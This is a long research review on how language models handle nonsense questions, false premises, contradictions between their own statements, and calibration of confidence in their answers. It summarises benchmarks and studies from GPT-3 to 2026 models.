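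GPT-3 labeled three meaningful questions as nonsense. One was whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and the answer is no, because there are nine muses and eight planets. It also responded "I don't know" to some very easy questions, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. When it gave an answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis concluded that, on a very small sample, GPT-3 separated the three categories better than chance but not reliably.

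These results only partly support Davis's suspicion. GPT-3 correctly answered "I don't know" when asked whether Lady Gaga's lawyer owns a schnauzer. If it had simply treated everything unusual as nonsense, it should have answered "yo be real". It also made a sensible distinction by answering "I don't know" about the name of the prophet Amos's mother and "yo be real" about the name of his pet lobster. When Davis ran some of the questions with rictic's prompt, GPT-3 gave wrong answers to the ones it had answered with "I don't know", so at least some of its false answers depended on which replies the prompt allowed.

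### What the warning gives away

The strongest objection, raised in the comments on rictic's post, was that telling GPT-3 that some of the questions are nonsense makes them much easier for it to identify.

Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text. Suppose 1 question in 10,000 is nonsense. This is the prior, the probability that a question is nonsense before anyone looks at its wording. A warning that nonsense is coming might raise it to 1 in 3. The commenter made up both figures, but with them we can calculate how much evidence the wording must then provide.

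The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 1 in 3 means odds of 1 to 2, and a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the question is nonsense than if it is sensible. So to become 80% confident that a question is nonsense, one needs

- with the warning: 4 ÷ (1/2) = 8
- without the warning: 4 ÷ (1/9,999) ≈ 40,000

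A few superficial clues could supply a ratio of 8. For example, a question that mixes words from distant subjects, such as "Obama" and "prime number", is a little more likely to be nonsense. If each such clue doubled the odds and the clues were independent, three would be enough after a warning, but it would take sixteen without one. The commenter compared this to a trick question in an exam. Students who understand the subject will spot the trick even if they don't expect one, while students who are lost will assume the question must have an answer.

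Sabeti's totals give an estimate of how good GPT-3's evidence was. It said "yo be real" to 93% of the nonsense questions and 19% of the sensible ones, a ratio of about 5. Leaving out the unknowable questions raises the ratio to about 12. That is roughly what the task requires after a warning, but far below what it requires without one. The sample is tiny, but the objection seems right about what rictic's and Sabeti's tests had shown.

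Hofstadter's conclusion still does not follow. For a base model, the probability that a question is nonsense differs from the probability that the next line of the text will say so. After five polite, direct answers, a network could represent a question as nonsense and still predict a sixth direct answer. Failures without a warning may come from poor detection, the style of the text, or both, and Hofstadter and Bender's examples do not show which.

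Sabeti remarked that you can prove that GPT-3 knows how to do something but not that it doesn't, because a slightly different prompt might get a much better result. This is broadly right, but failures that persist across many reasonable prompts do suggest that the model lacks the ability, and a success is weaker evidence if the tester adjusted the prompt after seeing the model's mistakes. The test also has to include sensible questions, some of them strange, because otherwise a model that merely reacts to unfamiliar wording will seem to recognize nonsense.

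Hofstadter had changed his mind about deep learning by the following summer, according to the LessWrong post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023).

### Nonsense without a warning

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, reportedly handled Hofstadter and Bender's examples without any special prompt. Tests that don't warn the model about nonsense are also fairer to assistants than they were to GPT-3, because developers train assistants to help the person asking, and going along with nonsense doesn't help them. Researchers have since moved on to questions that sound more reasonable. *BSBench* (2025) tested several models on 40 impossible questions, and their performance was far from perfect. Much of the later work concerns false premises, which are false claims assumed in a question.

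Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected science questions with faults that make them unanswerable, and tested four older models on 1,000 of them. They asked each model to answer the questions, then gave a hint that the question might have a problem and asked for an answer, and finally asked only whether the question had a problem. The table gives the percentage of questions in which each model recognized the fault, to the nearest whole number.

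| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, with a hint | Asked whether there is a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 49% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11% | 40% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 25% | 91% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10% | 28% | 75% |

This looks like the "yo be real" effect on a larger scale. In one question, Jake holds 561 of the 543 club cards in a deck and returns 111. GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 and replied 93 when asked to answer, but when asked if there was a problem, it pointed out that Jake could not hold more club cards than the deck contained.

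However, the last column probably overstates what the models could detect. Every question in the test was faulty, so a model that always said "yes, there is a problem" would have scored 100%. GPT-4's explanations show it found the real fault in at least some cases, but the test can't measure how often it would object to a good question.

Training that rewards models for answering seems a likelier cause of the gap than writing one token at a time, which is the explanation Ahn and colleagues give. After they trained Qwen on its own judgments of which questions were faulty, it objected to such questions much more often when asked to answer them, although it still wrote one token at a time.

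Newer models vary widely in how often they push back on nonsense questions. Arena, a site that compares AI models, describes a 2026 test called BullshitBench v2. Peter Gostev gave more than 80 models 100 nonsense questions written in professional language, without warning them. Three models judged whether each reply clearly pushed back. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the judges, did so on 91% of the questions, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro on 48%, and GPT-4o-mini on 2%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since. Some large models scored below 15%, so the differences don't simply follow general ability, and Arena is probably right that pushing back depends on specific training.

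A model can show signs of detecting nonsense and still get a low score. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* (2026) found explicit signs of detection in about 6% of the published replies that the judges had marked as accepting the nonsense. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, then invented a definition and a way to score it. The critique counts this as detection without refusal, which is a fair description, but the reply would still give the person asking a made-up measure.

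Longer reasoning often didn't help. The critique compared 25 pairs of settings, each for a single model, and found that more reasoning raised the score in 8 and lowered it in 11. It suggests that reasoning makes many models write longer replies, in which the judges give less weight to any objection. But some of the declines look real. Gemini 3 Pro told the user that the effect in question was zero when it answered without reasoning, but with reasoning it called the same question "magnificent" and proposed an answer. This case better fits Arena's explanation that training for reasoning teaches models to solve whatever someone gives them.

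BullshitBench also lacks sensible questions, so a model that objected to every question would score well there too. *Soohak* (2026), a test of research-level mathematics, deals with part of this problem by including flawed questions and accepting only replies that identify the flaw, so a bare refusal counts as wrong.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested several ways of catching false premises on questions with true premises as well as false ones. The methods that caught more false premises nearly always rejected more true ones too. Without outside evidence, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93 of 100 false premises from questions about cancer but also 78 of 116 true ones, so it was only about 1.4 times as likely to reject a false premise as a true one. That ratio was about 3.6 on simpler factual questions, and web search raised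 it to about 4.

Wang and colleagues also checked 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots and found a false premise in about 13%. That rate is a better starting point for judging today's assistants than the guess of 1 in 10,000, though it doesn't refute the guess, because false premises are much more common than outright nonsense. If 13% of questions contain a false premise, a checker needs a likelihood ratio of about 27 for 80% of its objections to be right. With a ratio of 1.4, only about 17% would be right.

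The main cause was that the models rejected premises they could not verify, much as GPT-3 had responded "yo be real" to questions it could not answer. Asking Gemini to reason first reduced the share of true cancer premises it accepted from 33% to 22%. With questions weighted by the 13% rate, the best method overall was to ask the question without telling the model to look for false premises. This ranking treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, which is questionable in medicine, where accepting a patient's false belief about a treatment could do far more harm than questioning a true one.

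## Contradictions between a model's own statements, 2021 to 2026

The tests described so far require someone to know the right answers, but a contradiction reveals an error even when nobody does. If a model gives one user 1932 as the year a bridge opened and gives another user 1937, at least one answer is false. Contradictions are also directly relevant to the 2020 complaint that GPT-3 had no tendency to notice and resolve inconsistencies.

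### What a contradiction proves

Researchers have mostly tested four kinds of logical consistency:

- Paraphrase: the model should give the same answer when the same question comes in different words.
- Negation: it should accept either a statement or its negation, and not both or neither.
- Implication: if it accepts that a poodle is a dog and that dogs are mammals, it should accept that a poodle is a mammal.
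- Answering and judging: if it answers "15" when asked for 7 + 8, it should agree that 7 + 8 = 15.

Negation gives the neatest result. Suppose a model judges n statements and their n negations, which makes 2n verdicts. Exactly one member of each pair is true, so if the model gives both the same verdict, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. If this happens in a share c of the pairs, those pairs contain cn wrong verdicts, so

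share of wrong verdicts ≥ cn / 2n = c/2

When a model gives the same verdict on a statement and its negation, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. If this happens in a share c of pairs, at least c/2 of all verdicts are wrong. In the other pairs, the verdicts are either both right or both wrong. If they are all wrong, the total share of wrong verdicts is c/2 + (1 − c), or 1 − c/2. A model that gives matching verdicts in 20% of pairs is therefore wrong between 10% and 90% of the time. A model that never does so could have any error rate from 0% to 100%. It would always be wrong if, for example, it rejected every true statement and accepted every negation.

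The bound holds only if the model interprets the negated question as a negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) points out that "Is it not probable that...?" can sound like an invitation to say yes. A model that answers yes to both this and the plain question has made a mistake, but perhaps only in interpreting the negated question.

### Different words, different answers

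Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word instead of continuing a text. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___", and limited the models to suitable answers. On the 31 kinds of fact with a single right answer, the best model gave the same answer to both paraphrases in 61.1% of pairs. In three paraphrases about where the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw was born, it filled in Amsterdam, Madagascar and Luxembourg.

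When the model answers two paraphrases differently in this test, at least one answer is wrong, so disagreement on 38.9% of pairs means that at least 19% of the answers were wrong. The model actually got about 52% of the standard wordings wrong. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact was perfectly consistent but right 23.1% of the time.

Khatun and Brown (2023), in *Reliability Check*, found similar inconsistency in a late version of GPT-3 that was trained to follow instructions. They asked it for yes-or-no verdicts on 1,268 statements, using four wordings of the question. The model gave its verdict a probability above 97.5% in at least 88% of cases, but its verdicts sometimes changed with the wording, especially on common misconceptions and controversial claims. When the question appealed to scientific knowledge, the model sometimes replied that there was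 no evidence for a true statement, although it supplied the evidence under another wording. It tended to agree when the user began with "I think".

Some of these changes were reasonable. For example, hobbits live in Middle-earth but not "in the real world", the phrase used in one of the wordings. Others are harder to justify. When asked whether men typically earn more than women in the same job, the model answered "no" under all four wordings, but when it could write a few sentences, three of its four replies agreed with the claim.

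### Writing the same sentence twice

In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) had four models write encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects. For each sentence, a program picked out a fact, removed its last part and asked the model to write the sentence again from the same starting point. ChatGPT first wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, and then that he was born in 1960. He was actually born in 1957. Annotators found at least one such contradiction for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences and 15.7% of GPT-4's.

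A reader would have seen only the first birth date, because the model wrote the second at the researchers' request. The figures therefore don't show that a sixth of the sentences contradicted something else in the same description. Still, the contradictions were a good sign of error. Two different dates can both be false, unlike a statement and its negation. Both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs, so about 82% of the sentences in those pairs were false.

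When ChatGPT saw both sentences and had to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, it found 83% of the contradictions, and 84% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions. When asked to remove the conflicting information in one pair, it wrote, "William T. Freeman was born in the United States." Repeating the detection and revision steps, then deleting any sentences that still clashed, removed 89.5% of the contradictions.

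The model compared the two sentences, but a program prompted it for the second one and paired them. Detection alone used 79 times as many tokens as writing the description. The repair works by deletion, so it never produced the year 1957, and it could remove a true statement if the original sentence was correct.

### Answering and judging

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a model's answers and judgements agree. A model that approved everything would always seem consistent, so the researchers designed the test to prevent this. In arithmetic, for example, they asked the model for one correct and one deliberately incorrect answer, then checked whether it approved the first and rejected the second.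 Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 averaged 76% over five tasks, from 95% on trivia to 52% on a task about which of two personas a text fits.

Disagreement between a model's answer and its later judgement of that answer can be useful. If a model gives a wrong answer and then rejects it, the test counts an inconsistency, but a useful self-check should do this. A model with perfect generator-validator consistency would never catch its own errors. GPT-4's score of 76% therefore does not show whether its answers or its judgements were wrong when the two disagreed.

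A model may also judge an answer correctly without that judgement affecting the answer it gives. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested twelve models in more than ten million trials. They measured separately whether a model could find an answer, whether it could judge a proposed answer, and whether it adopted the proposal when a source such as a calculator supplied it. In one example, a calculator gives 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. On problems with logical constraints, models adopted 93% to 100% of the invalid proposals that they had correctly rejected when asked only to judge them.

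The models did the judging in separate runs, so they were not ignoring a verdict they had just written. They could do the check but mostly did it only when asked, much like the models that solved faulty science questions without objecting.

### Checks without an answer key

Contradictions are especially useful for finding errors when nobody knows the correct answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a general method, which uses a relation P between questions that guarantees a relation Q between their true answers. If P holds for a set of questions but Q fails for the model's answers, at least one answer is wrong, even if no human can tell which. For example, rotating a chess board with no pawns cannot affect who should win, but in rare cases it drastically changed the evaluation given by Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays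 far better than any human.

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for forecasts and checked them for consistency. The probabilities that an event will and will not happen should add up to 1. Paraphrases should get the same forecast, and the predicted world record for the 100 meters should never get slower over time. Forecasts should also satisfy Bayes' rule, P(A|B) · P(B) = P(B|A) · P(A), because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. The table shows how often violations exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

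| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, asked to answer the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 looks much worse on Bayes' rule than on the other checks, partly because of the scoring. The researchers took the square root of the gap between the two sides of the rule, so a gap of 0.04 reaches the threshold, while negation requires a gap of 0.2.

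The last column shows what happened when GPT-4 was prompted to write out the opposite question and answer both together. It nearly stopped violating the negation rule but did no better on the other checks. The prompt seems to have given GPT-4 a way to pass one check rather than a more coherent view of the future. Fluri and colleagues treat this as a small piece of evidence that a model can become more consistent in one way without becoming more consistent in others.

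*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures inconsistency by the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from a model's forecasts. For example, if a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a bettor could sell it a ticket on each for 60 cents, with each ticket paying a dollar if that candidate wins. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate once the outcomes were known.

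### Letting a solver decide

A system that finds a contradiction must still choose which statement to give up. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) makes this choice with a solver, a conventional program that assigns truth values to statements. The system stores a question-answering model's true-or-false answers, the model's confidence in each, and rules such as "nothing is both a bird and a fish", each with a penalty for breaking it. The solver minimizes the total confidence of the answers it reverses plus the penalties of the rules it breaks, a problem called weighted MaxSAT.

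In one of the paper's examples, the model accepted that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Using invented numbers, suppose its confidence was 0.7 for "plant", 0.9 for "tree" and 0.8 for "vertebrate", and that breaking either of two rules carries a penalty of 1. The rules are that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate, and that every tree is a plant.

| Verdicts reversed | Confidence overridden | Penalties | Total cost |
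|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Vertebrate | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Plant | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Plant and tree | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

The other four combinations have penalties of at least 1.7, so the solver correctly rejects "vertebrate". Without the statement about trees, it would have wrongly kept "vertebrate" and rejected "plant", because the model was more confident in "vertebrate". But if the model's confidence in "tree" had been only 0.05, reversing both "plant" and "tree" would have had the lowest penalty, 0.75, and the result would have been consistent but wrong on all three statements.

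The real solver also made mistakes, such as changing the verdict "a rat is not a cat" to "a rat is a cat" because rats have tails and, according to the model, catch mice. Overall, it still raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0% on a set of 12,525 facts about animals and plants. The F1 score, which combines the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements that the model accepts, rose from 69.3 to 85.8.

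That gain is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers took the rules from databases of general knowledge and filtered many of them by hand, so the rules added correct information that the model may have lacked. They also labeled only some of the facts by hand and derived the other labels from the same rules, so a system that obeys the rules will tend to match the labels.

In this setup the network supplied raw verdicts and the solver did the reasoning. In a second version, a program selected relevant earlier verdicts to include in the prompt, and the network drew the conclusion. The network had answered that swallows have gills, but it correctly reversed this answer when the prompt included the verdict that a swallow is not a fish. Adding earlier verdicts to the prompt alone raised F1 to 79.5.

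Maieutic prompting, which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022, has GPT-3 explain why a statement would be true and why it would be false, then does the same for the explanations. It looks for explanations where GPT-3 gives opposite answers to the explanation and its negation. A separate network, not GPT-3, classifies which statements support or contradict each other, and a MaxSAT solver picks the best set, using GPT-3's confidence as weights. This improved accuracy on true-or-false commonsense questions.

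### Training for consistency

Another approach is to change the network itself. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty for giving different answers to paraphrases, while continuing its ordinary training on sentences about the same facts. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4% on kinds of facts left out of this training. Without the ordinary training, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%, presumably because the model could easily avoid disagreement by repeating the same few answers.

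Negation may need a different remedy. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) finds that adding "not" to a question can weaken a model's preference for its original answer without changing the answer. For example, "Canberra" might score 2 points above "Sydney" when the question asks for Australia's capital, and still score 0.8 above it when the question asks for a city that is not the capital. Doubling the effect of the "not" would put "Sydney" ahead by 0.4. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B to match scores exaggerated in this way. Its answers then changed under negation much more often, with little harm to its answers to the original questions. This training strengthens a response the network already had and does not compare one answer with another.

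In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2024), Ghosh and colleagues gave models relevant facts and asked them to judge compound claims built with "and", "or" and "not". The models' verdicts were often logically inconsistent, but further training made them more consistent.

Li and colleagues had an open assistant, Alpaca 30B, answer questions and judge its own answers, then trained it only on the cases where the answer and the judgment agreed. This required no answer key. Consistency rose from 65% to 86% after one round and 94% after three. Accuracy also improved on most tasks, mainly in the first round. The method can work when the model's errors in judging don't coincide with its errors in answering. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge errs on a fifth of the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones. It approves 56 right answers and 6 wrong ones,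 so about 90% of the approved answers are right. If the misconceptions behind the wrong answers also affect the judge, it approves those answers too, and filtering doesn't raise the share that are right.

Accuracy did not always rise with consistency. On a puzzle in which the model had to change one number in an equation, consistency rose from 82.4% after the first round to 97.0% after the third, while the share of correct answers fell from 63.1% to 47.5%.

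Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, labeled a set of claims true or false according to how well the labels fit together. A search program keeps changing the labels to raise a score. The score measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, minus a penalty for logical contradictions. The penalty helps rule out trivial solutions, such as labeling every claim true. Training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones for TruthfulQA and for judging solutions to school math problems.

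A program does the searching, but nearly all the information comes from the model, so the result is fairly good evidence that the model already had a distinction close to the one between true and false. Contrast-consistent search, an earlier method, looks for such a distinction in a network's activations. Logical consistency alone could not have identified the distinction, because reversing every label on a set of statements and their negations creates no new contradictions. The method also failed when the labels followed an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, which the model had no basis for predicting.

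In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to write out a consistency check before replying. The model answers a question, asks itself a related one and answers it, then answers the original again. If its two answers to the original question agree, it gives that answer, and otherwise it abstains. The related question may rephrase the original, reverse it ("Toronto is the capital of which country?") or ask about something that would follow from the answer. Of the nine types of related question, rephrasing worked best when used on its own, and the main experiments combined the best four.

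In one training example, the model names Eisenhower as the president when the first *Peanuts* strip appeared, then names Truman. It abstains, although Truman is correct.

Before this training, Gemma 2 9B answered 77.0% of a set of trivia questions correctly and 22.0% incorrectly. Afterwards the figures were 74.7% and 10.0%. Sampling several answers and abstaining when they disagreed did nearly as well for this model, with 74.0% and 11.3%, but it made some smaller models abstain far too often.

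The trained model runs the check without help, but its training relied on a larger model and an answer key. The larger model wrote the related questions and judged whether the attempts agreed. The researchers then used the answer key to keep only examples in which the model was right and consistent or wrong and inconsistent. The model was therefore never trained on errors that it repeats consistently, which this check cannot catch.

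It is also unclear how much the written comparison contributes. Gemma 2 9B abstained on about 15% of questions after training on examples it had generated itself, but on only 1.5% after training on examples from a Qwen model. If the training taught a general habit of comparing answers, the two sets of examples should have worked about equally well. Altinisik and colleagues suspect that different model families represent uncertainty differently. If they are right, the training may mainly teach a model to act on uncertainty it already represented, and the written contradiction may matter less than it appears to.

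## Whether a model can tell which of its answers are right, 2022 to 2026

A contradiction can reveal an error only if there are two answers to compare. Most people ask a question once, and an estimate from the model of how likely its answer is to be right would help them decide whether to trust it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters could make this estimate.

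### Asking whether an answer is true

The model first answers a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. The researchers then show it the question and its answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to option A.

The probability a model assigns to an answer's exact wording is a poor measure of its confidence in the answer, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. If a model splits its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", each wording gets only part of the total, even though both name the same person. Lettered options avoid this problem because each choice is a single token. In that format, the larger models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions.

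Judging their own answers was harder for the models. The researchers tested this on trivia, arithmetic, school math problems, short programs and passages with the last word missing. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. But with 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and the largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general.

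The gap in accuracy between these approved answers and all answers grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues take this as a sign that judging improves faster than answering, but the gap could grow even if judging stayed the same. Suppose a checker always approves 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 5% of a model's answers are right, then 17% of the approved answers are right, a gap of 12 points. If 50% are right, then 80% of the approved answers are right, a gap of 30 points. Most of their other measures of self-evaluation also improved with size, which is better evidence that larger models judge answers better.

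Small models' answers were easier for models of every size to judge than large models' answers, presumably because small models make cruder mistakes. A model's own mistakes are especially hard for it to detect, since they were plausible enough to the model for it to give them. Showing the model five of its own answers to a question before asking it to judge one of them improved its judgments considerably for short answers, but less for math solutions and programs.

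Replacing the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy. Even the largest model, which compared concrete answers well, chose "none of the above" too rarely.

### Estimating knowledge before answering

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They had a model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data included that question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They added an output to the network and trained it to predict the label.

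The estimate, P(IK), rose when the prompt included relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it was 18%. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, it rose to 78%, although the training had not included any such articles.

It transferred less well to other kinds of question. The table gives the AUROC of the largest model's estimates, where 0.5 is chance.

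| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing last word | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School math problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

After training on trivia alone, the model's estimates of whether it could supply a missing word were barely better than chance at separating the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. They were also badly calibrated, because the model gave low estimates for nearly all the questions. Arithmetic was the exception, perhaps because long numbers are an obvious sign of difficulty.

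P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is for any model rather than what this particular model knows. To test this, the researchers trained two models of the same size on different text and looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only A could answer and 41% on those only B could answer. Model B's average was 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. So the estimates contained some information specific to each model, but apparently not much.

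### Confidence after assistant training

These results came from base models. When Kadavath and colleagues tested assistants made from the same models, the assistants' probabilities were far too extreme. Training a model to be an assistant rewards preferred responses, so it tends to concentrate probability on whichever response earns the most reward. OpenAI reported a similar change in GPT-4 in 2023. Its charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterward.

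Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely restored the Anthropic assistants' calibration. On a true-or-false question, this turns a confidence of 99% into 86% and one of 90% into 71%. It doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so on such questions it improves calibration without affecting discrimination. The assistants had apparently kept much of their information about which answers were right, but their probabilities had become too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues warn that heavier reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

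Users of a chatbot usually can't see its probabilities, but they can ask how confident it is. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, shows a model its earlier answer and offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Studies of this verbal confidence have found very different results.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families 100 trivia questions and had them state their confidence with each answer. The AUROC was excellent, at 0.956 for one and 0.937 for the other, but the models made only nine and eight errors. Their stated confidence was somewhat unstable. When the researchers reworded the confidence question without changing its meaning, confidence in the same answers moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on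 average and crossed an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of them.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that four families of open models reported moderate confidence in their correct answers and high confidence in things they had made up. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, well below the chance level of 0.5. Reversing the ranking would turn 0.28 into 0.72, but users would have to know in advance that a model's confidence is inverted on the kind of question they are asking.

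*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on matching answers to their authors' ages. Claude Fable 5's confidence had a correlation of only 0.12 with being right, and the correlation was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence was about 88% almost regardless of the question. Stated confidence was a better guide to which model had produced an answer than to whether the answer was right. But the answers may have contained few clues to their authors' ages, and no confidence signal can pick out lucky guesses. Trivia is a fairer test, and results there suggest stated confidence can be very informative on familiar kinds of question.

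### Agreement across samples

Another signal is whether the model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. If it is making up an answer, it will probably make up a different one next time. Three well-known methods use this idea.

Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, samples several chains of thought and takes the most common final answer. The size of the majority can also be used to measure confidence. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, applies the idea to longer texts, such as biographies. It samples several more versions of the text and checks each sentence of the original against them. If the original gives 1955 as the year of birth and the other versions give five different years, that sentence is suspect.

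Counting matching answers is difficult when they are free text, because two answers can differ in wording but not in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They use a language model to group the sampled answers, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. They then compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out they are:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

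Here p(m) is the share of answers with meaning m. The result is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing. The table shows three invented sets of ten answers to the question about Australia's capital.

| Ten answers | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" 5 times, "It's Canberra" 5 times | 1.00 | 0 |
| "Canberra" 5 times, "Sydney" 3 times, "Melbourne" twice | 1.49 | 1.49 |
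| "Sydney" 10 times | 0 | 0 |

Semantic entropy correctly ignores the difference in wording in the first row, but it gives the same score to the third row, where every answer is wrong. All three methods have this weakness. For example, voting would unanimously select "Sydney". Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and aim their method only at arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next.

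Such consistent errors seem to be common. Meyer and colleagues sampled three extra answers to each trivia question. All three matched the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Agreement among the answers predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790 for the two models, well below those for their stated confidence. Combining the two signals gave no reliable improvement. More samples would probably help, since three give only a coarse measure, but they would not expose an error the model always makes.

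### What models learn when trained to predict their accuracy

If agreement misses errors a model makes consistently, training the model on its own record of right and wrong answers might catch them. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, tried this with ten small open models, using multiple-choice questions on scientific and other academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. As with P(IK), the models estimated their accuracy before answering. The researchers tested them on topics left out of training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology.

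They compared the estimates with two quantities. Accuracy on a question is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Output consistency is

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. It is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts everything on one option. For example, a model that gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

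Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the average correlation was 0.73, and it rose for every model and every set of questions. Some of the gain may come from a change of method, because the researchers asked the models to state their confidence as a number before training but measured it with a probe on the network's activations afterwards. The training also changed the network and left it unable to answer questions, so in effect a retrained copy of each model was predicting the accuracy of the original.

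On the medical questions, estimates from the copy of Qwen3.5 9B correlated more strongly with the original model's consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). When the original reliably chose the same wrong option, the copy's estimate of its accuracy was often far too high. The estimates also never fell below 25%, the score for guessing among four options, although the original's accuracy was often near zero. On arithmetic, the estimates correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

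Yax and colleagues think the difference depends on how closely the test resembles the training. The arithmetic test problems fell between easier and harder types in the training set, while ophthalmology is a separate subject from the rest of medicine. Two further results support this explanation. Models trained on arithmetic went back to tracking consistency when tested on science or medicine. Across about 38,000 test questions, the estimates tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training set. Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training.

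There is a simple reason to expect the floor at 25%. Suppose a predictor can see the original model's probabilities p₁ to p₄ but has no idea which option is right, beyond trusting that those probabilities are calibrated. Option i is then right with probability pᵢ, in which case the accuracy is also pᵢ. The best prediction is therefore

expected accuracy = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²

This value is never below 1/4, and it rises as the probabilities become more concentrated, as consistency does. In the example above it is 0.94, whether or not the favored option is right. To predict an accuracy below chance, the predictor would need some evidence that the favored option is wrong.

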